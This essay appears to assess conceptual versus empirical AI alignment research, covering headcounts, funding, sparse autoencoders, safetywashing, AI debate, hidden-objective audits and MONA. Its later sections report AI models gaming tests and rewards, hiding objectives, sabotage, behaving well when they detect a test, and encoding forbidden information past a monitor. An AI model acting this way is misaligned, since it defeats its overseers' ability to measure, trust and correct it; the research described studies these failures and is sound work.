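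If we replace the 12 theorists in McAleese's table with Arb Research's ranges, and allow 1 to 10 people for agent foundations, theorists make up between 2.5 and 12 percent of technical staff. This leaves out the 500 or more people in iterative alignment, most of whom McAleese did not count. Including them lowers the range to between 1 and 7 percent. Whether to include them depends on whether RLHF counts as alignment research, because much of their work is making products behave as customers and developers want. Arb Research qualifies its own estimate, describing it as over 500 "in some sense".

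The theory agendas have 65 of the links, or 8 percent. A section on alignment involving many people or many AI systems has another 62, and counting all of those as conceptual would give 16 percent, though several report experiments. As with the conference papers, the links are sorted by subject. Joe Carlsmith's essay on giving AIs safe motivations is under model specifications, and Jan Kulveit's essay on the psychology of language models is under character training, so the real share of conceptual links is probably above 8 percent. There are also errors in the other direction, since the links on natural abstractions include an experimental paper on whether different models come to represent the world in similar ways.

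The number of links per person varies widely between agendas. The review lists 65 links for between 15 and 83 theorists, but 18 for more than 500 people in iterative alignment. The difference is partly because the review selects what to list, and because engineers at AI companies put much of their work into models and internal reports. OpenAI, for instance, now publishes much of its safety work in the long documents that accompany new models. Judging the field by its publications would therefore give a much clearer picture of the theorists' work than of the engineers'.

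Arb Research warns that the review is shallow. The team spent about two hours on each entry and had little specialist knowledge of most agendas. After publication, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, complained that the entry on its work listed three papers under titles that did not exist, along with a placeholder link to an invented critique. The links to the papers were correct, and the current version has the right titles. The staff ranges may still be right despite such errors, but they are best read as orders of magnitude. According to the review's *Methodology* page, the same people and work can appear under several agendas, so adding up the ranges may count people more than once.

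The review relies on public information, so it misses work shared only in private documents. It also mostly captures what the team calls "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems one can already write a paper about. Early conceptual work is often left out because its purpose may be to find out what the problem is. The review therefore probably understates conceptual work among independent researchers and small groups. It also omits unpublished engineering at the companies, where many more people work, so it is hard to say which omission matters more.

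### Grants

Money is harder to divide than staff because funders tend to describe their grants by topic. Arb Research does not compile funding figures, but its list of links includes a call for proposals from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that offered $40 million across 21 areas of technical safety. That figure is the call's budget and does not show how much went to theory.

The funders named under each agenda are a weaker clue. Arb Research's review names Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, as a funder of about 25 agendas. Most of these are in interpretability, evaluations and the study of how models behave. Only one, the learning-theoretic agenda, is in the theory section. But the review names no funder for seven of the nine theory agendas, so Coefficient Giving may support some of them too.

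The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs the Alignment Project with other governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. The fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Individual grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. If all the money went to these 60 projects, the average grant would be about £450,000.

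Theory is prominent in the fund's plans. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The first four, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for applicants, are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic and game theory, and probabilistic methods. Some winning projects are clearly theoretical. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes one in which Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. Economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

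Other projects are harder to classify. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser, an algorithm that adjusts a model during training. Their optimiser should reach solutions with known probabilities, which could make the results of training easier to predict. The idea comes from mathematics, but the grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

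UK AISI has published totals and a list of winners, but no sum for theory. Even an exact sum would reveal little about the field as a whole because, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the fund deliberately chose areas that it thinks the safety community underrates. A large share for theory would therefore suggest that theory is scarce elsewhere. Still, the fund could change the staff numbers noticeably. If a third of the 60 projects are theoretical and receive average grants, and a year of a researcher's time costs £150,000, the fund would pay for 60 person-years of theory, against the 12 people in McAleese's narrow count. It may not continue at that rate. In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer, but the project's website now says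 that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

A smaller fund supports more applied work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports awards of more than $5 million to 11 grantees, after calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents.

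Grants also leave out what AI companies spend on their own research. Arb Research puts Google DeepMind's 2024 spending at £1.3 billion, excluding most of the computing costs for its Gemini models. If 2 percent of that went to alignment, it would be £26 million, about as much as the whole Alignment Project. The companies employ mostly empirical researchers, so counting only grants would overstate the share of alignment spending that goes to conceptual work.

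### Why the share of money differs from the share of people

A theorist costs little more than a salary, while someone who trains or tests large models also needs computing power. Let *h* be the theorists' share of the staff, and let an experimenter cost *r* times as much as a theorist. The theorists' share of the money is then

*h* / (*h* + *r*(1 − *h*)).

If half the staff are theorists and each experimenter costs twice as much as a theorist, theory receives a third of the money. If theorists make up 6.8 percent of staff, which is the generous estimate, theory receives 3.5 percent of the money when an experimenter costs twice as much as a theorist and 1.4 percent when an experimenter costs five times as much. At that fivefold ratio, a funder that divided its budget equally between theory and experiments would support five theorists for every experimenter.

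Cash grants alone can understate this difference. When the Alignment Project launched, the technology news site DIGIT reported that the project would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits in addition to its grants. Experimenters will presumably use most of these credits, so a table of cash awards would make experiments look cheaper than they are. The same problem occurs on a larger scale at companies that let their own researchers use spare computing capacity, since that cost may never appear in a safety budget.

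## How can one tell whether work has low value?

Headcounts and budgets show how much effort goes into conceptual work, but even a small effort can be wasted. Testing the claim that most alignment discussion has little value requires a measure of value, and a fair test applies the same measure to experiments. Possible measures are citations, peer review, forum votes, LessWrong's yearly vote on older posts, expert ratings, and whether the work is later used in a method.

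### Citations, peer review and votes

A citation shows that a later author found a work worth mentioning, though perhaps only to refute it. Citation counts also depend on how many people write about a subject. Conference papers on interpretability far outnumber those on agent foundations, so an agent foundations paper with ten citations may have reached more of its possible audience than an interpretability paper with a hundred. Citation counts are an even worse measure for forum posts, which are rarely cited at all. A post that changed what a team worked on can have no citations if the team only talked about it.

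Peer reviewers can catch errors and reject old ideas, but they judge a paper before anyone has had a chance to use it. Conceptual researchers seldom submit to conferences, so the lack of a review is weak evidence about the value of their work.

Forum votes come quickly and cover every post, but they record what readers liked in the first few days, so a proof that only thirty people can follow is unlikely to score as high as a post with a wide audience. LessWrong's highest-scoring post of 2024, with 612 points, asked for donations to the site, and the runner-up, with 590, announced an album of songs.

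### Votes a year later

LessWrong's annual review corrects for some of this by making voters wait. Users nominate, review and vote on posts that have been up for at least twelve months, as the prediction market *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty* explains. The site gave these totals in *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*:

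| Year of the posts | Posts written | Nominated | At least one review and a positive vote total | Selected as best of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6,264 | 662 (10.6%) | 209 (3.3%) | 50 (0.8%) |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 671 (13.9%) | 196 (4.1%) | 50 (1.0%) |

Nominations seem to depend more on how much time voters have than on how many posts deserve one. The number of posts fell by 23 percent between the two years, while the number of nominations hardly changed. About a hundred people wrote reviews each year. The 86 percent of 2024 posts that received no nomination therefore didn't necessarily have low value. The organisers also select fifty posts regardless of how many are good. The totals cover every subject on the site, so they don't show the rate for alignment discussion alone.

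In the LessWrong vote on posts from 2024, Joe Carlsmith took first place and had six posts in the top fifty. He mainly writes essays, so the voters still valued some discussion a year after it appeared. However, the voters are people who like reading LessWrong, and they were only comparing posts with each other. Their votes cannot show that the best essay was worth more than an experiment its author might have helped with.

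A panel of experts could make that comparison by rating essays and experiments together without knowing who wrote them, though the experts would probably disagree a good deal about which results matter. Arb Research collects critiques of many research agendas and tracks work that did not succeed, but it does not score individual papers.

The measure closest to what critics want is whether work is later used in a method. This measure is slow, because years can pass before an idea leads to a procedure, and it doesn't count an essay that persuades a team to drop a bad experiment. It also favours whatever companies need for their products, including RLHF.

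### Why most posts can be worthless without the writing being a waste

Suppose that a hundred posts each take three days to write. One saves experimenters 300 days of work, nine save 10 days each, and ninety save nothing. Together, the posts take 300 days to write and save 390, so the writing is worthwhile even though 90 percent of the posts are useless. A single post provides 77 percent of the benefit. Without it, the other ninety-nine would take 297 days to write and save 90.

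When one post in a hundred holds nearly all of a forum's value, a typical post is almost no guide to the total. Someone who reads twenty of the hundred at random has an 80 percent chance of missing the valuable one, and would then honestly report that the forum is mostly idle talk.

Other sciences also produce many papers that few people cite, but an uncited paper isn't quite equivalent to a post without a nomination. A paper no longer counts as uncited after a single citation, even from its own author, while a nomination requires a reader who remembers the post a year later. Conference papers have also passed a selection process that forum posts never face, so a fair comparison would include the rejected papers.

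Anyone who defends a body of work by saying its value is concentrated in a few items has to name those items, because the numbers would look much the same if even the best post were worthless. Bad posts also take up readers' time. Reading all of LessWrong's posts from 2024 would take about 800 hours at ten minutes each.

### Do other teams check the results?

In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. This matters because critics of discussion often assume that experiments are more reliable because other people can check them. Four of the papers were on RLHF, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. Navaie coded them by himself, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of papers that cite such a check runs from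 0 to 27.8 percent.

The width of that interval depends on the sample size. When none of *n* papers has a feature, the upper limit by Navaie's method is 3.84 / (*n* + 3.84), which is 27.8 percent for ten papers. If one alignment paper in five cited an independent check, a random sample of ten would still contain no such paper about 11 percent of the time. Navaie's full study will have at least thirty papers, and if none of thirty cited a check, the upper limit would still be 11 percent.

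Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. The pilot supports a weaker conclusion, because he counted only checks cited in the original paper. Other teams usually replicate a result after publication, so a paper would still score zero even if three groups later confirmed its finding. The pilot also has no comparison group from mainstream machine learning, where Navaie says replications are uncommon too.

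Navaie also scored eight influential alignment papers from 0 to 2 on eight research practices, and a second coder scored three of them. All eight papers scored zero for full reporting, which includes failed experiments, and for structured accounts of uncertainty. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero, but his own table gives averages of 0.75 for the RLHF papers and 1 for the interpretability and robustness papers. Under his rules, a score of 1 means strong internal checks but no outside check. These scores do not measure a paper's value, since the four RLHF papers helped to establish the field's most widely used method despite scoring zero on two practices.

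### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability offers a case where researchers went back and asked whether a large body of experiments had been useful. The technique was the sparse autoencoder (SAE). As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, because the model represents more concepts than the list has places. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites the list *x* as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

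*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a direction, and each *f* measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards the SAE for reproducing *x* accurately while keeping almost all *f* values at zero. Researchers hoped each of these values, called latents, would represent a concept people could name, such as danger or profanity.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting harmful user requests from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some of the requests included a jailbreak, text designed to get past a model's refusals. The team compared SAEs with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of all the activations, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE latents to pick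 up fewer irrelevant patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts.

The opposite happened. The linear probe, trained on 4,046 examples, was almost perfect on 3,850 test prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Probes that used a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Those that used about twenty latents fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the test prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the SAEs' reconstructions than on the original activations, so the SAEs were losing information that the task needed.

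SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set didn't. The team removed such differences before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler techniques could reveal such flaws about as well.

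Smith and colleagues considered their own results discouraging but not enough to change direction. They cut back their SAE research because other projects had also found poor results when using SAEs for probing, removing knowledge from models and steering them. These results are not all independent, since the Kantamneni paper has five authors, two of whom also worked on the DeepMind paper. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs looked promising at first several times during the Kantamneni project, but the advantage disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a good simple alternative.

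*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which has no authors in common with either group, later reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. In the ICML conference version, three of four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well while finding few of the features behind them.

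For much of 2024, the Google DeepMind team judged its SAEs mainly by how accurately they reproduced activations with a given number of latents. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) calls this a significant tactical error. The measurements kept improving, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be to be useful, and counting papers would not have revealed this problem.

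The work still had some value. The team continues to regard SAEs as a powerful way to discover things that nobody thought to look for. In the auditing exercise by Marks and others, for instance, SAEs helped researchers uncover the model's hidden objective, though ordinary semantic search was also a good baseline.

### The move to pragmatic interpretability

In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his DeepMind team stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to solving safety problems on today's models. Each project now needs a proxy task, an objective test that shows whether the work is getting closer to its larger goal. The team tries simple methods first and allows about two weeks for open-ended exploration before looking for a proxy task. Arb Research estimates that 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on this approach, compared with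 100 to 200 on reverse engineering, so most of the field has not adopted it.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and measured a misalignment rate of 0 percent. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's activations, to capture this recognition. When they subtracted the vector while the model ran, the measured rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better.

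A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can hardly ever say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. This is a good argument against requiring every researcher to have a proxy task. The DeepMind team doesn't require that. It accepts ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several and claims only that an additional researcher is likely to do more good with proxy tasks. But it also wants to judge the ambitious work by its success on tasks, and the objection is a good argument against doing so.

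In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh criticizes the approach for committing to neither of two aims: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." Google DeepMind admits that metrics can mislead, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly announce a lie. Such a detector could pass its test and still miss any serious deception.

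### Safety scores that rise with general ability

The same problem affects many published safety results. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They collected 26 chat models' scores on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Using principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, they reduced these to one capability score per model, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

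A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the general tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 89% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82% |
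| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 79% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which answers users prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

A company could train a larger model and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so making a model larger would not have fixed it.

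These correlations are less informative about individual methods. The Brier score, one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across models, but Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a fair way to compare two techniques on a single model. Researchers also use QuALITY and GPQA to study scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they could not do themselves. If such an experiment measures how much better the human judges become, the correlation between the model's own score and its capability does not show whether the method works. A property can also be important even if it correlates highly with capability. For example, people want models to avoid falsehoods even if capability is what helps them do so.

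Ren and colleagues place little value on discussion. For most research areas they list "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides, then turn to the correlations. They have a point, since an essay could not have shown that ETHICS tracks capability while MACHIAVELLI does not. But someone first had to distinguish safety progress from general progress, and two of Ren's co-authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had discussed that distinction in an earlier, mostly philosophical paper.

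The results come from models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and the correlations may be different for current ones. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting each new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Later proposals include BetterBench (2024), a framework for assessing benchmarks, and STREAM (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. The Sonnet 4.5 episode has since given another reason for caution, because the score improved when the model got better at noticing that it was being tested.

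### Value per item and value per hour

Essays usually take much less work than experiments. For example, if an essay takes three working days and an experimental paper takes 200 (two people for five months), an average essay needs only about one sixty-seventh of the value of an average paper to be worth as much per day of work.

Success rates and readers' time complicate this. Suppose that one essay in a hundred and one experimental paper in five are useful, and that a useful essay is worth as much as a useful paper. Suppose also that people spend ten minutes reading an essay and thirty reading a paper. The time spent per useful item, in eight-hour days, is then as follows.

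| What the cost includes | Days per useful essay | Days per useful paper |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' time only | 300 | 1,000 |
| Authors' time, and 500 readers for every item | 1,342 | 1,156 |
| Authors' time, and 500 readers for useful items but 50 for the rest | 414 | 1,044 |

Essays do better than experiments in the first and third rows and slightly worse in the second. These figures are invented, but they show that the comparison can depend on how quickly readers abandon a bad essay. Even if 99 percent of essays are useless, it doesn't follow that their writers should have been running experiments.

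Unsuccessful experiments can also waste more effort than unsuccessful essays. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 full-time equivalents were working on sparse coding, mainly sparse autoencoders, in 2025. If a quarter of that year's work had little value, between 12 and 25 person-years were wasted, compared with the 12 person-years contributed by all the theorists in McAleese's narrow count.

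## Has conceptual work led to usable methods?

Some conceptual work has led to methods, but slowly, and AI companies routinely use few of them. In three well-known cases, it took six to eleven years for an idea from an essay or a theoretical paper to lead to a working experiment on language models. One of the results was audits for hidden goals, which Anthropic now uses to check its models before release. Other theoretical programmes, some just as old, have produced nothing that people apply to real models.

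### Debate

People who train a model on their own judgements can only reward the good answers they recognise. To get round this problem, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two copies of a model argue while a person judges. Each copy gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the copy that said the most useful true things. Each copy is trained to win. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully.

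One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge can check whether a single number is prime but cannot count them all, so the rules require Alice to say how many of the primes lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits it again. After about twenty rounds they reach a single number, and the judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime.

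The general result comes from complexity theory. Let *H* be a judge who can do any computation whose length grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question *q*. In a debate of two statements, Alice wins if she has a statement *x* that the judge accepts whatever reply *y* Bob gives:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each additional statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" and can let the judge settle more questions. If the number of statements can grow with the question, a judge can use perfect play to settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers are easy to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy because real models do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms.

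In a small experiment in the same paper, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent, and with four pixels from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. The dialogue models of 2018 were far too weak for debates in ordinary language.

The first experiments with debate in natural language were disappointing. In its survey of earlier work, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debates between people in 2022 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 experiment found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, debates between language models helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could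 not see, but results were mixed when the debaters had no such advantage. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that Google DeepMind found no benefit on closed-book tests of knowledge and science.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong opinions. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims about the disease. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others a single copy argued for one side, a side that was correct half the time by design. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while accuracy with the single adviser fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, and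 the latter was not statistically significant.

Much of that advantage comes from how often the single adviser argued for a falsehood. From the published counts, judges were right about 84 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If judges kept reacting the same way, a single adviser that argued for the truth more than about 70 percent of the time would do better than debate. Debate is therefore useful mainly when an adviser is often wrong or dishonest, which is the case alignment researchers worry about.

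While these experiments went on, theorists worked on a flaw in the original proposal. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subquestions that neither side can answer. The opponent may know that one of the subquestions contains an error but be unable to find it. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in practice.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only has to give each subclaim a probability instead of finding the error. Alice then picks one of his numbers and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she has hidden the error so well that she can't find it herself, she has no reliable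 way to show which of Bob's numbers is wrong. The paper proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice with about as much computation as she uses.

However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly doubting every step. If an argument needs all ten of its independent steps and Bob gives each a probability of 95 percent, the conclusion has a probability of 60 percent. At 90 percent per step, it falls to 35 percent. If any six of the ten steps were enough, the conclusion would stay above 99 percent in both cases. Alice can count on winning with a correct argument only if small doubts about its steps barely change the probability of its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable.

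An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Proofs evidently do get checked, since three of the authors listed on the July 2026 revision found the error, and fixing it changed the result.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to follow the new rules. Both players started from a language model with one billion parameters, and they debated questions about long passages of text. The training failed. The players settled into strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and argue that the small scale is not the whole explanation. But they trained only very small models on a task that is hard for such models, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.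 It does show that two competent people could not get a working method simply by following the theorem.

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used simpler rules and much stronger models. They started from reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model rather than a person scores the answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the trained model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic. The solver's reward was the fraction *r* of the judge's eight votes that favoured its solution, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*.

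| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the weak judge and training on correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas it fell without the critic. This second result is more useful because, on tasks with no known answers, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. With an even weaker judge, another round of debate partly made up for the judge's weakness.

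The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default, and that avoiding this takes some care and repeated adjustment. The experiment was also limited to mathematics.

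Even if debate worked everywhere, it would not be a complete alignment method. A commenter on *PSA*, a 2026 forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligent systems, points out that debate only produces rewards, and a model can earn good rewards without having good aims. Debate may also work less well on stronger systems, where it matters most. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison by Engels and others of four oversight games. Debate did best, but every game worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

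### Deceptive alignment and audits

The second line began with *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an essay that contained no experiment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues pointed out that training selects a model for how it behaves and does not directly determine what the model aims at. An agent trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door.

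Deceptive alignment is a worse version of this. The model understands what its training rewards and behaves accordingly, but only as a means to some other goal. More training on good behaviour might not help, since the model already behaves well whenever it expects to be judged. This raises the practical question of how to find out what a well-behaved model is trying to do, which ordinary tests do not reveal.

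Six years later, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, turned the question into an exercise. Hubinger was also one of its lead authors. The researchers first taught a language model about errors in the reward models that companies use for RLHF, such as a preference for certain irrelevant features. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited errors that it had read about but that the training had never rewarded. This suggests that it had picked up the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and it also concealed that aim.

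Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how it had been trained, and three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searches through the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing itself. The 2019 essay had described the problem, but none of these techniques came from it. The exercise was also easier than the case in the essay, because the researchers knew the model had a hidden objective, having put it there on purpose. A model that acquired one by accident might hide it differently.

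Other people can now use this work. In December 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the model and its data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) followed with 56 models that have different hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation, and do not disclose them when asked. Researchers can run a new auditing tool on all 56 models and count how many times it detects the hidden behaviour.

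Anthropic also tested the audits it runs on its own models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, then gave these and two other models to a person working with an automated auditing agent. The pair identified all three saboteurs and did not flag the other two models. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have a one-in-ten chance of guessing all three. More importantly, the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so the test did not cover deceptive alignment in the sense of the 2019 essay.

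### Short-sighted agents and human approval

The oldest of the three lines goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano wrote about agents that act on approval instead of pursuing goals. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after long thought, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Unlike an agent that pursues a badly specified goal, Arthur has no reason to hide his mistakes from Hugh unless Hugh would approve of hiding them. According to the essay, the drawback is that Arthur's decisions can only be as good as those of the weaker of the two, since he will reject a brilliant move that Hugh would not recognise as good.

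Eleven years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and credited Christiano's version. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step *i* that maximises all the rewards that follow,

*r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *γ* is a discount of at most one on later rewards. An agent under MONA learns to maximise only

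*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ,

where *A*ᵢ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans that look sensible to the overseer one step at a time.

A grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole illustrates the difference. The task ends when a camera sees a box go in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. If pushing in one box as intended takes 10 steps and blocking the camera to push in both takes 30, the agent earns 0.90 points the first way and 1.70 the second, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the second reward does not count towards the decision to block the camera, and the overseer has no reason to approve of blocking it.

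Farquhar and colleagues also ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests that almost any program would pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests it had not seen.

In the other experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. By design, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. For instance, it described the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The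 model trained with MONA did not signal nationality through tone.

The experiments also corrected the essay on one point, its suggestion that hindsight could improve Hugh's ratings. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened after a separate, frozen copy of the model finished the task, the smuggling came back. An overseer who judges by results rewards whatever produces them, including tricks that nobody has noticed. Argument alone probably could not have settled this, because hindsight sounds like an obvious improvement.

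MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that prints the expected test results. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer would not understand, as the essay predicted. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably do not need it and present it as preparation for much more capable ones. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid experiment and takes up the original paper's open question of how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary training. MONA is clearly a method, but developers do not yet have much reason to use it.

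### Theory without a method so far

MIRI has the longest record of theory in the field. One of its early problems was how an agent could safely build a successor. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe. To approve a successor that reasons in the same way, the agent must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, no consistent proof system of this kind can prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The agent could therefore approve only successors with weaker proof systems, so each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI called agents that avoid this decline "tiling agents".

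"Logical Induction" (Garrabrant et al., 2016), a paper on logical uncertainty, treats the probability of a mathematical statement as its price in a market. It requires that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The paper proves that an algorithm can set prices that meet this requirement, and that the resulting probabilities have many other sensible properties. However, the algorithm is far too slow for practical problems.

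Nobody has turned either result into a procedure for language models, partly because the problems were about a different kind of system. Language models do not wait for a proof before they act, so the obstacle that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found does not arise for them in that form. Researchers may still find uses for the mathematics, but after a decade or more there is no sign of one in the training or testing of models.

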